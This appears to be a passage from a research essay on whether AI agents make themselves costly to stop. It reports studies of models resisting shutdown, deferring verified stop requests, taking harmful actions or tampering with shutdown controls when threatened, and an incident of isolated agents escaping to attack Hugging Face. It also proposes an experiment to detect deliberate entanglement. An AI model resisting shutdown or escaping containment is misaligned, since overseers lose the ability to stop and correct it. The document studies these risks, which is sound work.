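Suppose the hospital saves a complete copy of the old system before the move, and doctors begin entering new orders in the new system straight away. Restoring the copy removes the wrong doses, but it also loses every new order, which staff then have to reconstruct from notes and memory. Reverting causes 5 units of harm plus 8 for each hour of new orders lost. After *t* hours, the total is

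5 + 8*t*.

Letting the agent continue still causes 40 units of harm. Suppose this time that all of the harm is in the future, because the wrong doses matter mainly once the wards rely on the new system alone. Reverting is worthwhile until 5 + 8*t* reaches 40, at 35/8 hours, or about 4.4 hours.

The hospital could reduce the loss with a replayable log. A separate program would record each new order as a doctor enters it, in a format the old system accepts. After restoring the copy, the hospital would run the recorded orders through the old system. Suppose this cuts the harm from 8 units an hour to 1.

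| Hours since the move began | Harm from reverting without the log | Harm from reverting with the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 29 | 8 |
| 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 10 | 85 | 15 |

Without the log, a pharmacist who notices the errors after three hours can still save the hospital 11 units by having the agent revert. Two hours later, reverting does more harm than carrying on, even if everybody knows the doses are wrong. The hospital might then do better to stop the agent and correct the doses by hand, if it has enough pharmacists. With the log, reverting is worthwhile throughout the move and for 25 hours afterwards, provided the program keeps recording.

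The remaining unit an hour is for orders that a person has to check, because no program can tell which dose the doctor would have wanted. Suppose the agent wrongly converted a dose of 10 milligrams to 20, and a doctor then halved it to 10. If the program replays the instruction to halve the dose, the patient gets 5. If it replays the final figure, the patient gets 10, which the doctor saw and approved but might not have chosen if the screen had shown the right dose from the start.

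If an undo lost nothing and restored everything, stopping would always return the hospital to its position before the job. Any agent would then meet Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, with that position set as zero. But even with the log, this hospital ends up as much as 15 units worse off if it reverts during the move.

The hospital could also ask doctors to keep using the old system until pharmacists have checked and approved each batch of the agent's work. This would slow the move, and some orders would need copying across later.

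The operator is more likely to undo the agent's work if doing so is easy. The log therefore raises *v*, the chance of an intervention, which gives an agent that cares about keeping its work in place more reason to interfere with the log. The hospital should keep both the log and the saved copy where the agent can't change them.

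## Stopping a system that others depend on: the model withdrawal of June 2026 and the laws

A hospital can find out what depends on its own agent before stopping it, but a company that supplies an AI model to thousands of businesses may know little about what depends on the model. It may also have to stop all their work at once. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, withdrew its two newest models from every customer in a single evening, three days after people began using them.

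### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations for defensive security work.

Two days later Amazon told US officials that its researchers had *jailbroken* the model, meaning they had got round its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic therefore complied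 within five hours of the legal order, but about nine hours after the government first set a deadline.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

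The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The hospital had a similar problem when its agent shared the laboratory's messaging service. A way to separate users would have let American customers keep their access, though not foreign ones.

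Other companies also had to act, because they resold the models or built them into their products. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access in every region, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day.

### What customers lost

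Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that customers had a few hours at most to prepare before losing access, and that developers found automated work halted partway through tasks. Companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, a result that a government worried about China presumably did not intend.

In an early test, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. If a similar job had stopped halfway, the engineers would have faced over a month of work, unless another model could take over. A company can become dependent on an agent this fast almost immediately, because once a project is planned around the agent's speed, working by hand is far too slow to finish on time.

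Some of the dependence may have been hard to see. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents for connections to the two models. It also warned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company using such software could have come to rely on Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

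Nearly 150 security specialists, worried about losing a defensive tool, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, already had access to Mythos models through Anthropic's defence programme. Anthropic had started sharing an earlier Mythos model in April, so some of these firms had used Mythos models for up to two months, but Mythos 5 itself for only a few days.

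In Europe, the withdrawal caused alarm mainly because it set a precedent. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. He also said there was no ready alternative. Marchandon, in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, found that large companies were speeding up plans to use several providers.

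These accounts are mostly anecdotes about lost time and hurried switching, and warnings about what might happen next. None identifies a cyberattack that succeeded because a defender had lost Mythos 5. The people warning of harm may well have been right, but many also had a professional interest in getting the models back. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the heads of companies such as Nvidia and Adobe pressed the administration to restore access. Sourbut predicted this sort of resistance from people who would be hurt by unplugging a system, though here it came after the models were withdrawn.

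### Falling back on another model

Anthropic's other models kept running. The obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which already received certain requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. But a writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had a software project that Fable 5 was handling well, and the site's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the withdrawal stopped the project completely because the Opus models were much less accurate at the job.

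Four days after the withdrawal, Opus 4.8 also had problems. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an error rate of around 10 per cent for nearly two hours, initially on all the Opus and Sonnet models. The report does not connect the errors to customers moving over from Fable 5. Still, a company with Opus as its only fallback would have had some requests fail, with no other model to switch to.

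For important work, ServeTheHome suggests using a router, a program that sends requests to a different model when the usual one is unavailable. It also asks what would happen if several leading models went offline together. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The delay did not cut off any existing users, but it shows that one government can restrict two suppliers at about the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that essential institutions that share models or infrastructure may fail together.

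A second AI supplier is therefore a good fallback when one company has a technical fault, but less useful when the reason for stopping applies to many models. If researchers found that several companies' models shared a dangerous flaw, for instance, switching between them would not help, and the hospital would need pharmacists who could do the work themselves.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 members, including companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios,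 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly different product.

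The order in which organisations regained access suggests that the government took dependence into account, though trust could also explain it. Organisations defending power or water supplies could plausibly claim to need the model more than most. Officials also trusted these organisations, and Lutnick's letter dealt with the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Dependence and trust would have favoured much the same organisations, so we can't tell how much either mattered.

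### What three days of dependence can show

The withdrawal shows that entanglement can develop without any help from an agent. Within three days, Anthropic had sold a useful product, customers had built work around it, and stopping it had done harm.

The government went ahead, so the withdrawal doesn't show that such harm keeps people from stopping a system. Much of the disruption fell on businesses and foreign users rather than on the officials who gave the order, and harm to others may do little to discourage the person deciding. This weakens the advantage an agent could expect from entangling itself. An agent that wanted protection from this government would have needed to make itself necessary to the government.

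The June withdrawal is also weak evidence of what would happen after years of use. On 12 June companies still employed the people who had done the work on 8 June, and they still had the older models. Apart from work left half finished, most were probably little worse off than if they had never had Fable 5. After five years of use, they might have lost the staff, forgotten the procedures and signed contracts that assumed the agent's speed.

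The US Defense Department's move away from Anthropic is a slower case, although there is little public evidence about it. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use. In late June, Wingrove and Metz reported that the department was still moving to find other AI providers, and The Indian Express reported that the blacklisting was due to take effect later in the year. A gradual removal gives the department time to find and test replacements, but in the meantime the armed forces keep using a supplier that their own leadership considers a security risk.

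The government made the two decisions in response to different worries, so the contrast between them doesn't by itself show that it was patient when its own work was at stake and abrupt when other people's was, though that may be true. Military purchasing is also normally slow, so a delay of some months isn't good evidence that Claude had become hard to remove.

### SB 1047 and the duty to consider disruption

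The June order was an export control, which governments designed for goods and technology crossing borders rather than for services already in use. Some lawmakers have tried to write rules specifically for stopping AI systems. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, and to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

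The clause addresses the harm that a shutdown can do to people who have no connection with the developer. It would also have given developers a reason to find out who depended on them. But "as appropriate" is so vague that a developer might read the clause as a duty to warn hospitals an hour before the shutdown, or as permission to leave a dangerous model running because hospitals use it.

A developer is also badly placed to make this judgement. It loses revenue when it stops a model, so it may be too ready to believe that stopping would be disastrous. It may also know too little about how its customers use the model. In June even Anthropic's business customers had to search their own software to find where they were using Fable 5, and Anthropic is unlikely to have known more about those systems than they did.

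Newsom objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost instead of where people used them. His criticism also applies to the disruption clause, although he didn't aim it there. The disruption from stopping a model depends on its use, and can range from almost none when it is writing birthday poems to a great deal when it is managing a water supply.

### Fallback duties

A law can instead try to make stopping an AI system less disruptive, by requiring whoever runs an essential service to be able to run it without the system. This puts the duty on the organisation that knows what the system does there, and leads it to prepare before an emergency.

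An early version of Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have required companies using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control within a reasonable time and to test a plan for operating without the AI. The enacted version appears to require only a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards. A company could probably comply without ever testing what happens when the AI is switched off. The Act's main purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict people's use of computers, so it is an unlikely place for a strict shutdown rule.

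In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. They recommend keeping people in charge of important decisions and designing systems so that an AI failure doesn't halt essential operations. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during an outage. The guidance is closer to a real fallback than anything in the Montana Act, but it isn't legally binding.

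Fallback duties can also fail, because a plan can stay on file for years after the last person who could carry it out has retired. To check that the plan works, an inspector would have to make the organisation run without the AI for a day and watch. The June withdrawal was an unwelcome test of this kind, and the companies that had no alternative found out while the stakes were still fairly low.

### Few laws require a stop

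Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart. Even Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, one of the more specific provisions, leaves most of these questions open.

The government's order of 12 June, as Anthropic described it, gave no test that the company could pass to get its models back, so customers couldn't tell whether to wait a weekend or rebuild their software. Waiting made sense if the models would return on Monday, but not if they would be gone for a year. A rule for restarting would have made this stop less disruptive without making it any weaker.

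In July 2026 a member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Congress still hadn't enacted a federal law on stopping AI when Perez published his article in October. He dislikes the term "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when lawmakers also have to decide who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop goes wrong. In Clark's terms, a law that only guaranteed a reliable switch would increase people's capacity to intervene but not their propensity to do so.

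Perez found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he studied. Where a stop had been possible, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing. This gives little support to the idea that fear of disruption explains most missed stops so far. However, two language models coded the incidents, and an incident report might not mention that somebody decided against stopping a system because it would cause too much trouble.

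His proposals have two layers. The first would make stops possible by requiring that an agent can be stopped at every point where someone could intervene, creating emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level, and giving regulators and independent evaluators access to evidence. The second would prepare for a stop that fails, and includes spare capacity and fallbacks that don't rely on AI.

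These fallbacks would be just as useful when the stop works, and regulators may need them in place before using the emergency powers. An order to a cloud company could cut off one model, as Amazon's cloud business did in June, but an order to shut down a whole data centre would also interrupt payrolls and access to hospital records that had nothing to do with the agent. Without fallbacks, a regulator would have good reason not to order a shutdown of the whole data centre.

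### Whether the law should count disruption

Suppose two suppliers sell hospitals an agent for moving medication orders, and one in ten of these agents develops a fault that would do 40 units of harm if the agent kept running. The first supplier spends 3 units on a fallback, so stopping its agent would do 5 units of harm. The second spends nothing on a fallback, so stopping its agent would do 45.

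If a regulator orders a stop only when stopping does less harm than carrying on, it will stop the first supplier's faulty agents and leave the second's running. The second supplier has saved 3 units on every sale and never loses a customer to a shutdown. It has protected its position by failing to make a good investment, much as Shleifer and Vishny's manager does by making a bad one. Other suppliers will have a reason to do the same.

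A regulator that ignores disruption will stop both. That removes the second supplier's protection, but its customers suffer 45 units of harm instead of the 40 the fault would have caused. The patients are worse off, and they had no part in choosing the supplier.

The threat of a stop might still persuade the second supplier to build a fallback, but only if it has to pay for the disruption. Without a fallback, it would expect to pay a tenth of 45, or 4.5 units per agent. With one, it would spend 3 units on the fallback and expect to pay half a unit for disruption, a total of 3.5. If the patients bear the disruption instead, the supplier saves 3 units by not building a fallback, and a tough regulator only hurts the patients.

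A duty to have a fallback avoids this choice, but fallbacks cost money. For a regulator that weighs disruption, each fallback reduces the harm from a faulty agent from 40 units to 5. If one agent in ten is faulty, a fallback is worth 3.5 units on average, slightly more than the 3 it costs. If only one in twenty is faulty, it is worth 1.75 and the duty wastes money. This is a reason to limit such duties to places where a failure would be serious, as the Montana Act and the CISA guidance do by concentrating on infrastructure. I think a fallback duty is the better approach there, mainly because the regulator doesn't have to estimate disruption during a crisis using figures from the company it wants to stop.

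Regulators will still sometimes face an entangled system with no fallback. They could then change how they stop it to limit the disruption, rather than leave it running. In June, for example, if the government had already had a list of the infrastructure defenders, it could have exempted them from the start, and they would have kept Mythos 5 during the two weeks it took to approve their access.

That exemption would have made sense because the government was worried about who was using the models. If it had distrusted the models themselves, exempting power companies and water suppliers would have left a dangerous system running where it could do the most damage. A regulator that distrusted the models would have to stop the agents there first, so these organisations most need to be able to work without them.

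## Do present AI agents make stopping costly?

No AI agent in the cases so far entangled its work to avoid being stopped, though in theory some agents would have a reason to. To find out whether present agents do this, researchers would have to watch how those agents arrange their work before anyone asks them to stop, but most experiments begin only when the request arrives.

### How often agents stop when asked

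*ShutdownMod* covers 63,000 tests. In each one, the researchers stopped a recording of an agent's work partway through, added a stop request and asked a model what to do next. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software. In Terminal-Bench 2, they carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. SWE-chat contains real developers' sessions with a coding agent. The researchers tried seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

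Agents sometimes come across fake instructions, because anyone who can edit a file an agent reads can write "stop" in it. The researchers therefore digitally signed each stop request and let the model check that it came from the operator. The model could stop, refuse or defer. Refusing, deferring and simply carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2 (%) | SWE-chat (%) |
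|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Non-compliance was rare, but its rate depended heavily on the setting. Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, so a developer who tested it only on fixing bugs would have badly underestimated how often it failed to comply. The kind of work may not fully explain the difference, because the three settings also had different interfaces and scoring rules.

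A model with a non-compliance rate of zero did not necessarily stop every time, because the researchers excluded responses that contained neither a valid decision nor any attempt at the task. On Terminal-Bench, these made up 6.1 per cent of Fable 5's responses and 20 per cent of DeepSeek's.

On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine.

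The researchers blocked every command the models issued, so these results show what the models chose to do, and no running program had to shut down. The models may also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models read samples of the transcripts and rated those from the two benchmarks as almost certainly tests, but rated those from SWE-chat only about as test-like as transcripts of ordinary use.

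### What changes when a model can't check the sender

In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the signatures and the option to check them. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen, from 3.9 to 29.1 per cent for Kimi and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 3.6 to 16 per cent. The only rates that did not rise were Grok's on SWE-bench, which stayed at 0, and DeepSeek's on Terminal-Bench, which fell from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent.

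Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The tests without signatures counted any response that didn't register a decision as non-compliance, whereas the main tests left some of these responses out. If both sets counted everything except a stop as non-compliance, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench would be 6.1 per cent in the main tests, rather than 0, and 23 per cent without signatures. Six of the seven models would still do worse on Terminal-Bench without signatures.

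Doubt about the sender probably explains some of the rise, though in 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses the model neither refused nor deferred. Models from the same company also differ a lot. In a test with a single wording on 50 SWE-bench tasks, again without signatures, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply 44 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always complied.

A model that stops readily may also stop for the wrong person. The researchers hid fake stop requests in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. An operator who wants an agent that stops easily therefore has to give it some way to tell whether a stop request came from the operator.

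### How often agents cite unfinished work

The researchers used another AI system to sort the reasons that models gave for not complying. The stated reason was that the task came first, or was nearly finished, in 26 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 27 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 34 per cent on SWE-chat. Because non-compliance was rare, these reasons appeared in only about one test in a hundred on Terminal-Bench and a smaller share in the other settings.

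Other responses had less to do with the task. On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent called the request suspicious, and most of those came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. On SWE-bench, 52 per cent gave no reason. A stated reason may also differ from what caused the behaviour.

Models complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. This fits the idea that unfinished work affects compliance, because nobody gains from finishing a cancelled job. But the requests also differed in other ways, and when they had no signatures, the models complied most often with a request from a "human overseer".

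Deferring accounted for about 54 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 19 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 16 per cent on SWE-bench. In one case, Kimi confirmed that the request was genuine but then deferred because it had not yet submitted a finished bug fix. Some deferrals look more like mistakes. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but still chose "defer".

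All six requests were for an immediate stop. An agent that asked for a short wind-down therefore failed, whether it wanted the time to make its work safe to leave or to keep delaying the stop.

### Whether the point of interruption matters

If agents resist mainly to protect unfinished work, one might expect them to resist more as they get closer to finishing. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose unevenly from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of each recording to 1.2 per cent in the last. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Models also said more often late in a recording that they had nearly finished.

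The other settings showed no such rise. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent just past the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end, largely because Qwen treated later requests as less suspicious. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

The researchers measured position by counting messages or command results, not work completed. An agent might spend half its messages reading files and then make every important change in the next two. These results therefore can't show whether agents resist more in a fragile intermediate state. That would require a separate measure of how much harm a stop would do at each point.

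### The study of interrupted maths problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested the effect of an unfinished task more directly in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (revised January 2026). They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

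Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with its task, and still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that unclear instructions explained much of this. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but not which took priority. In a similar test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs when instructed to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took precedence. It complied just as reliably when told that a newer model would replace it. With the clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini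 also did not try to avoid the shutdown.

The original researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive and also thought the models were mostly trying to complete their task. They pointed out that their own very clear instruction hadn't eliminated resistance in every model. Someone who searches long enough can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, but finding it doesn't explain why the behaviour appeared.

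The two sides agree on the point most important to entanglement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models always complied with a shutdown that came after the task was complete, even under the original instructions. In Clark's terms, the agent then loses nothing by stopping, so *L* is zero.

This version of the task also happened to make the models lose work if they stopped early, because they had to submit all their answers at the end and the shutdown came before they could. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning about either finishing the task or saving its progress. Saving each answer as the model went along would reduce that loss, and might reduce the resistance as well.

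Clearer instructions seem a good remedy for an agent that doesn't know whether to stop. They help less with entanglement, because an instruction such as "a stop request takes priority over your task" covers what an agent should do once it receives a request, but not how it should organise its work beforehand.

### Harmful actions when an agent faces shutdown

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in workplace scenarios that contained no malicious instructions. Each scenario offered a harmless way to deal with a problem and a harmful one, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. In scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or new restrictions, the models took the harmful action 15.8 per cent of the time.

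This figure measures how often agents did one of the listed harms, not how often they refused to stop. An agent that leaked a file could count towards it even if it then shut down on request. Quietly making itself indispensable wouldn't count unless the agent also did one of the listed harms. The rate was lower than the average of 20.9 per cent across all the motives that Chen and colleagues studied. They suggest that developers have trained models especially heavily on shutdown. If so, that training might not carry over to entanglement.

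Scenarios that tempted agents to save effort produced the highest rate, 26 per cent. This may be the more worrying result, because an agent could easily entangle its work by taking shortcuts, such as leaving all the cleanup to the end.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on seven tasks. In two of them, a machine or a training run was about to shut down, and the agent could either request an extension through official channels or tamper with the controls. The other five offered different shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

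Blocking the official route, so that the agent couldn't finish without the shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing the task's importance had no comparable effect. This suggests operators could prevent some interference by giving agents a legitimate way to ask for more time. But tampering with shutdown controls isn't entanglement, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't offer agents a choice between work that was easy to stop and work that wasn't.

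### Resistance in real incidents

The 2022 Cruise robotaxi was one of only two cases of resistance among Perez's 1,213 incidents. The other was xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers. Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it, though this might mean only that the first fixes didn't work. Nothing in Perez's account suggests that either system had made itself costly to stop.

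This low count is only somewhat reassuring. About 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, many of which were vehicles or robots, and the database leaves out unreported incidents.

In 340 of the incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. Researchers looking for operators who were deterred by the consequences of stopping could start with these cases, though people also fail to stop systems for other reasons, as the riders at Davis station did.

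More recently, agents have got round controls outside a simulated test. Perez describes an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before it knew whose agents they were. This was a serious breach of the limits on where the agents could act, but it doesn't show that they would make it harmful to stop them.

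### Testing the sceptical case

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this supports the much stronger claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons not to read too much into the study of maths problems: it used only one task, that task involved no significant harm, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions helped.

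*ShutdownMod* supports much of this. It used 150 tasks and sessions and found mostly low rates of resistance. Grok 4.6 almost always complied, although its predecessor, Grok 4, had resisted the most in the earlier study. But some models kept working after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine, and Qwen's behaviour varied a lot between settings. These results don't show how an agent would behave if a great deal depended on its stopping.

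Thorstad also objects to Thornley's argument that an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers the results of staying on. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat the unpleasant things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request to shut down can change what an agent prefers, because the request is evidence that something may be going wrong and because an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

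I find this reply persuasive about refusing to stop, but less so about entanglement, because an agent chooses how to arrange its work before anyone asks it to stop. If its choice makes stopping disruptive enough, the operator may never make the request that would have changed its behavior.

Thorstad could reply that an agent which respects people's wishes would know that they want to be able to stop it without much disruption. That may be true, but the agent would also have to notice that moving the names before the doses affects how much disruption stopping it would cause.

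Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, even one that leads to strange behaviour in other situations. Thorstad replies that real models generalise better than this, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. But an agent that has learned to stop when asked would have to generalise further than in the snake example to keep its work easy to stop. Qwen's uneven results suggest that even stopping when asked doesn't always carry over from one kind of work to another.

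In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed requiring an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down. Thorstad deliberately sets aside this broader requirement, which is closer to what entanglement threatens.

### Raising the cost before a request arrives

An agent that badly entangled its work and then obeyed every request to stop would get a perfect score in *ShutdownMod*. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges a similar gap: its tests would miss an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. The tested models couldn't entangle anything in response to a possible stop, because each one received a recording of earlier work that it couldn't change.

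Some evidence suggests that agents make stopping harder by accident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that turned routine requests into background programs with no end condition. One agent, Ash, set up two such programs and reported that setup was complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash warned that the programs would be hard to manage or stop later, but left the existing two running.

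Freezing Ash wouldn't necessarily stop those programs, and if people came to rely on them, removing them would do some harm too. Nothing in the description suggests that Ash set them up to avoid being stopped, and a background program is an obvious way to keep watching a file.

Agents can also carry on with a task because they fail to register that the request has changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents working on websites while users added to, revised or withdrew their requests. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. An operator might mistake this for resistance when the agent had lost track of what the user wanted.

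No published experiment seems to measure whether agents deliberately choose more entangled work when they think someone may stop them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with simulated records.

### A possible test

Suppose researchers ask an agent to move 1,000 simulated patients' medication orders and tell it that two plans are acceptable. It can move one patient at a time, or move everyone's names first and everyone's doses later. The researchers design the plans to take equally long, cost the same and give equally accurate results if nobody interrupts them, and check this by running both to completion many times. They also halt each plan at many points and count the patients whose orders are incomplete. Moving one patient at a time should leave at most one patient with incomplete orders, while moving all the names first could leave hundreds.

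The agent then chooses a plan under one of three conditions:

- *No stop expected*: the instructions don't mention a stop.
- *Random stop*: halfway through, the hospital will stop half of its agents at random to free up computers.
- *Cost-based stop*: halfway through, the operator will review the work and stop the agent unless stopping would do more harm than letting it continue.

An agent that cares only about finishing has no reason to choose names-first when the stop is random, because its choice can't affect whether it is stopped. It does have a reason when the stop depends on how costly stopping would be, so the important comparison is between these two conditions. Comparing the cost-based stop only with no stop would be less informative, because any mention of a stop might change how an agent plans.

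| What drives the choice | Random stop | Cost-based stop |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task at any price | No reason to choose names-first | Names-first |
| Keeping the work safe to interrupt | One patient at a time | One patient at a time |
| A habit unrelated to stops | The usual plan | The usual plan |

If an agent chose names-first in 60 per cent of runs under every condition, that would be a bad habit the hospital should correct. If it chose names-first in 20 per cent of runs when stops were random and 50 per cent when they depended on the disruption they would cause, the agent would appear to be responding to the chance of discouraging the operator. That difference would be much better evidence of deliberate entanglement than the half-moved records alone.

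A small effect would take more runs to detect. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 300 runs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. To detect a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, they would need about 1,100 in each condition. Both numbers are much smaller than the 63,000 tests in *ShutdownMod*.

The researchers would have to swap the order and names of the plans between runs, in case models tend to pick whichever comes first. They should also put the information about the stop in ordinary work documents, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with the pressures in their tasks, because asking which plan is harder to interrupt would reveal the experiment's purpose. A fourth condition could explicitly tell the agent to keep its work easy to stop. If that removed the effect, operators would have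 a very simple remedy, at least for this kind of choice.

An agent might choose the safer plan and then not follow it, so the researchers should let it do the work and interrupt some of the runs. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a useful method, which is to send a halt after an agent's first or second command, when work always remains, and count how many more commands it runs. In the hospital test, the researchers could also count the patients with incomplete orders at the time of the halt and again when the agent stops.

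A further version could make names-first slightly slower, to measure how much time an agent would give up to make a stop less likely. Thornley's Third Theorem is about this kind of trade. Another version could let agents write their own plans, since operators seldom give an agent two equally good ones. Reviewers who didn't know which condition each plan came from would then judge how harmful it would be to interrupt, though it would be harder to tell whether the agent chose a fragile plan to discourage a stop or because it seemed the best way to do the job.

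## Designs meant to keep stopping cheap

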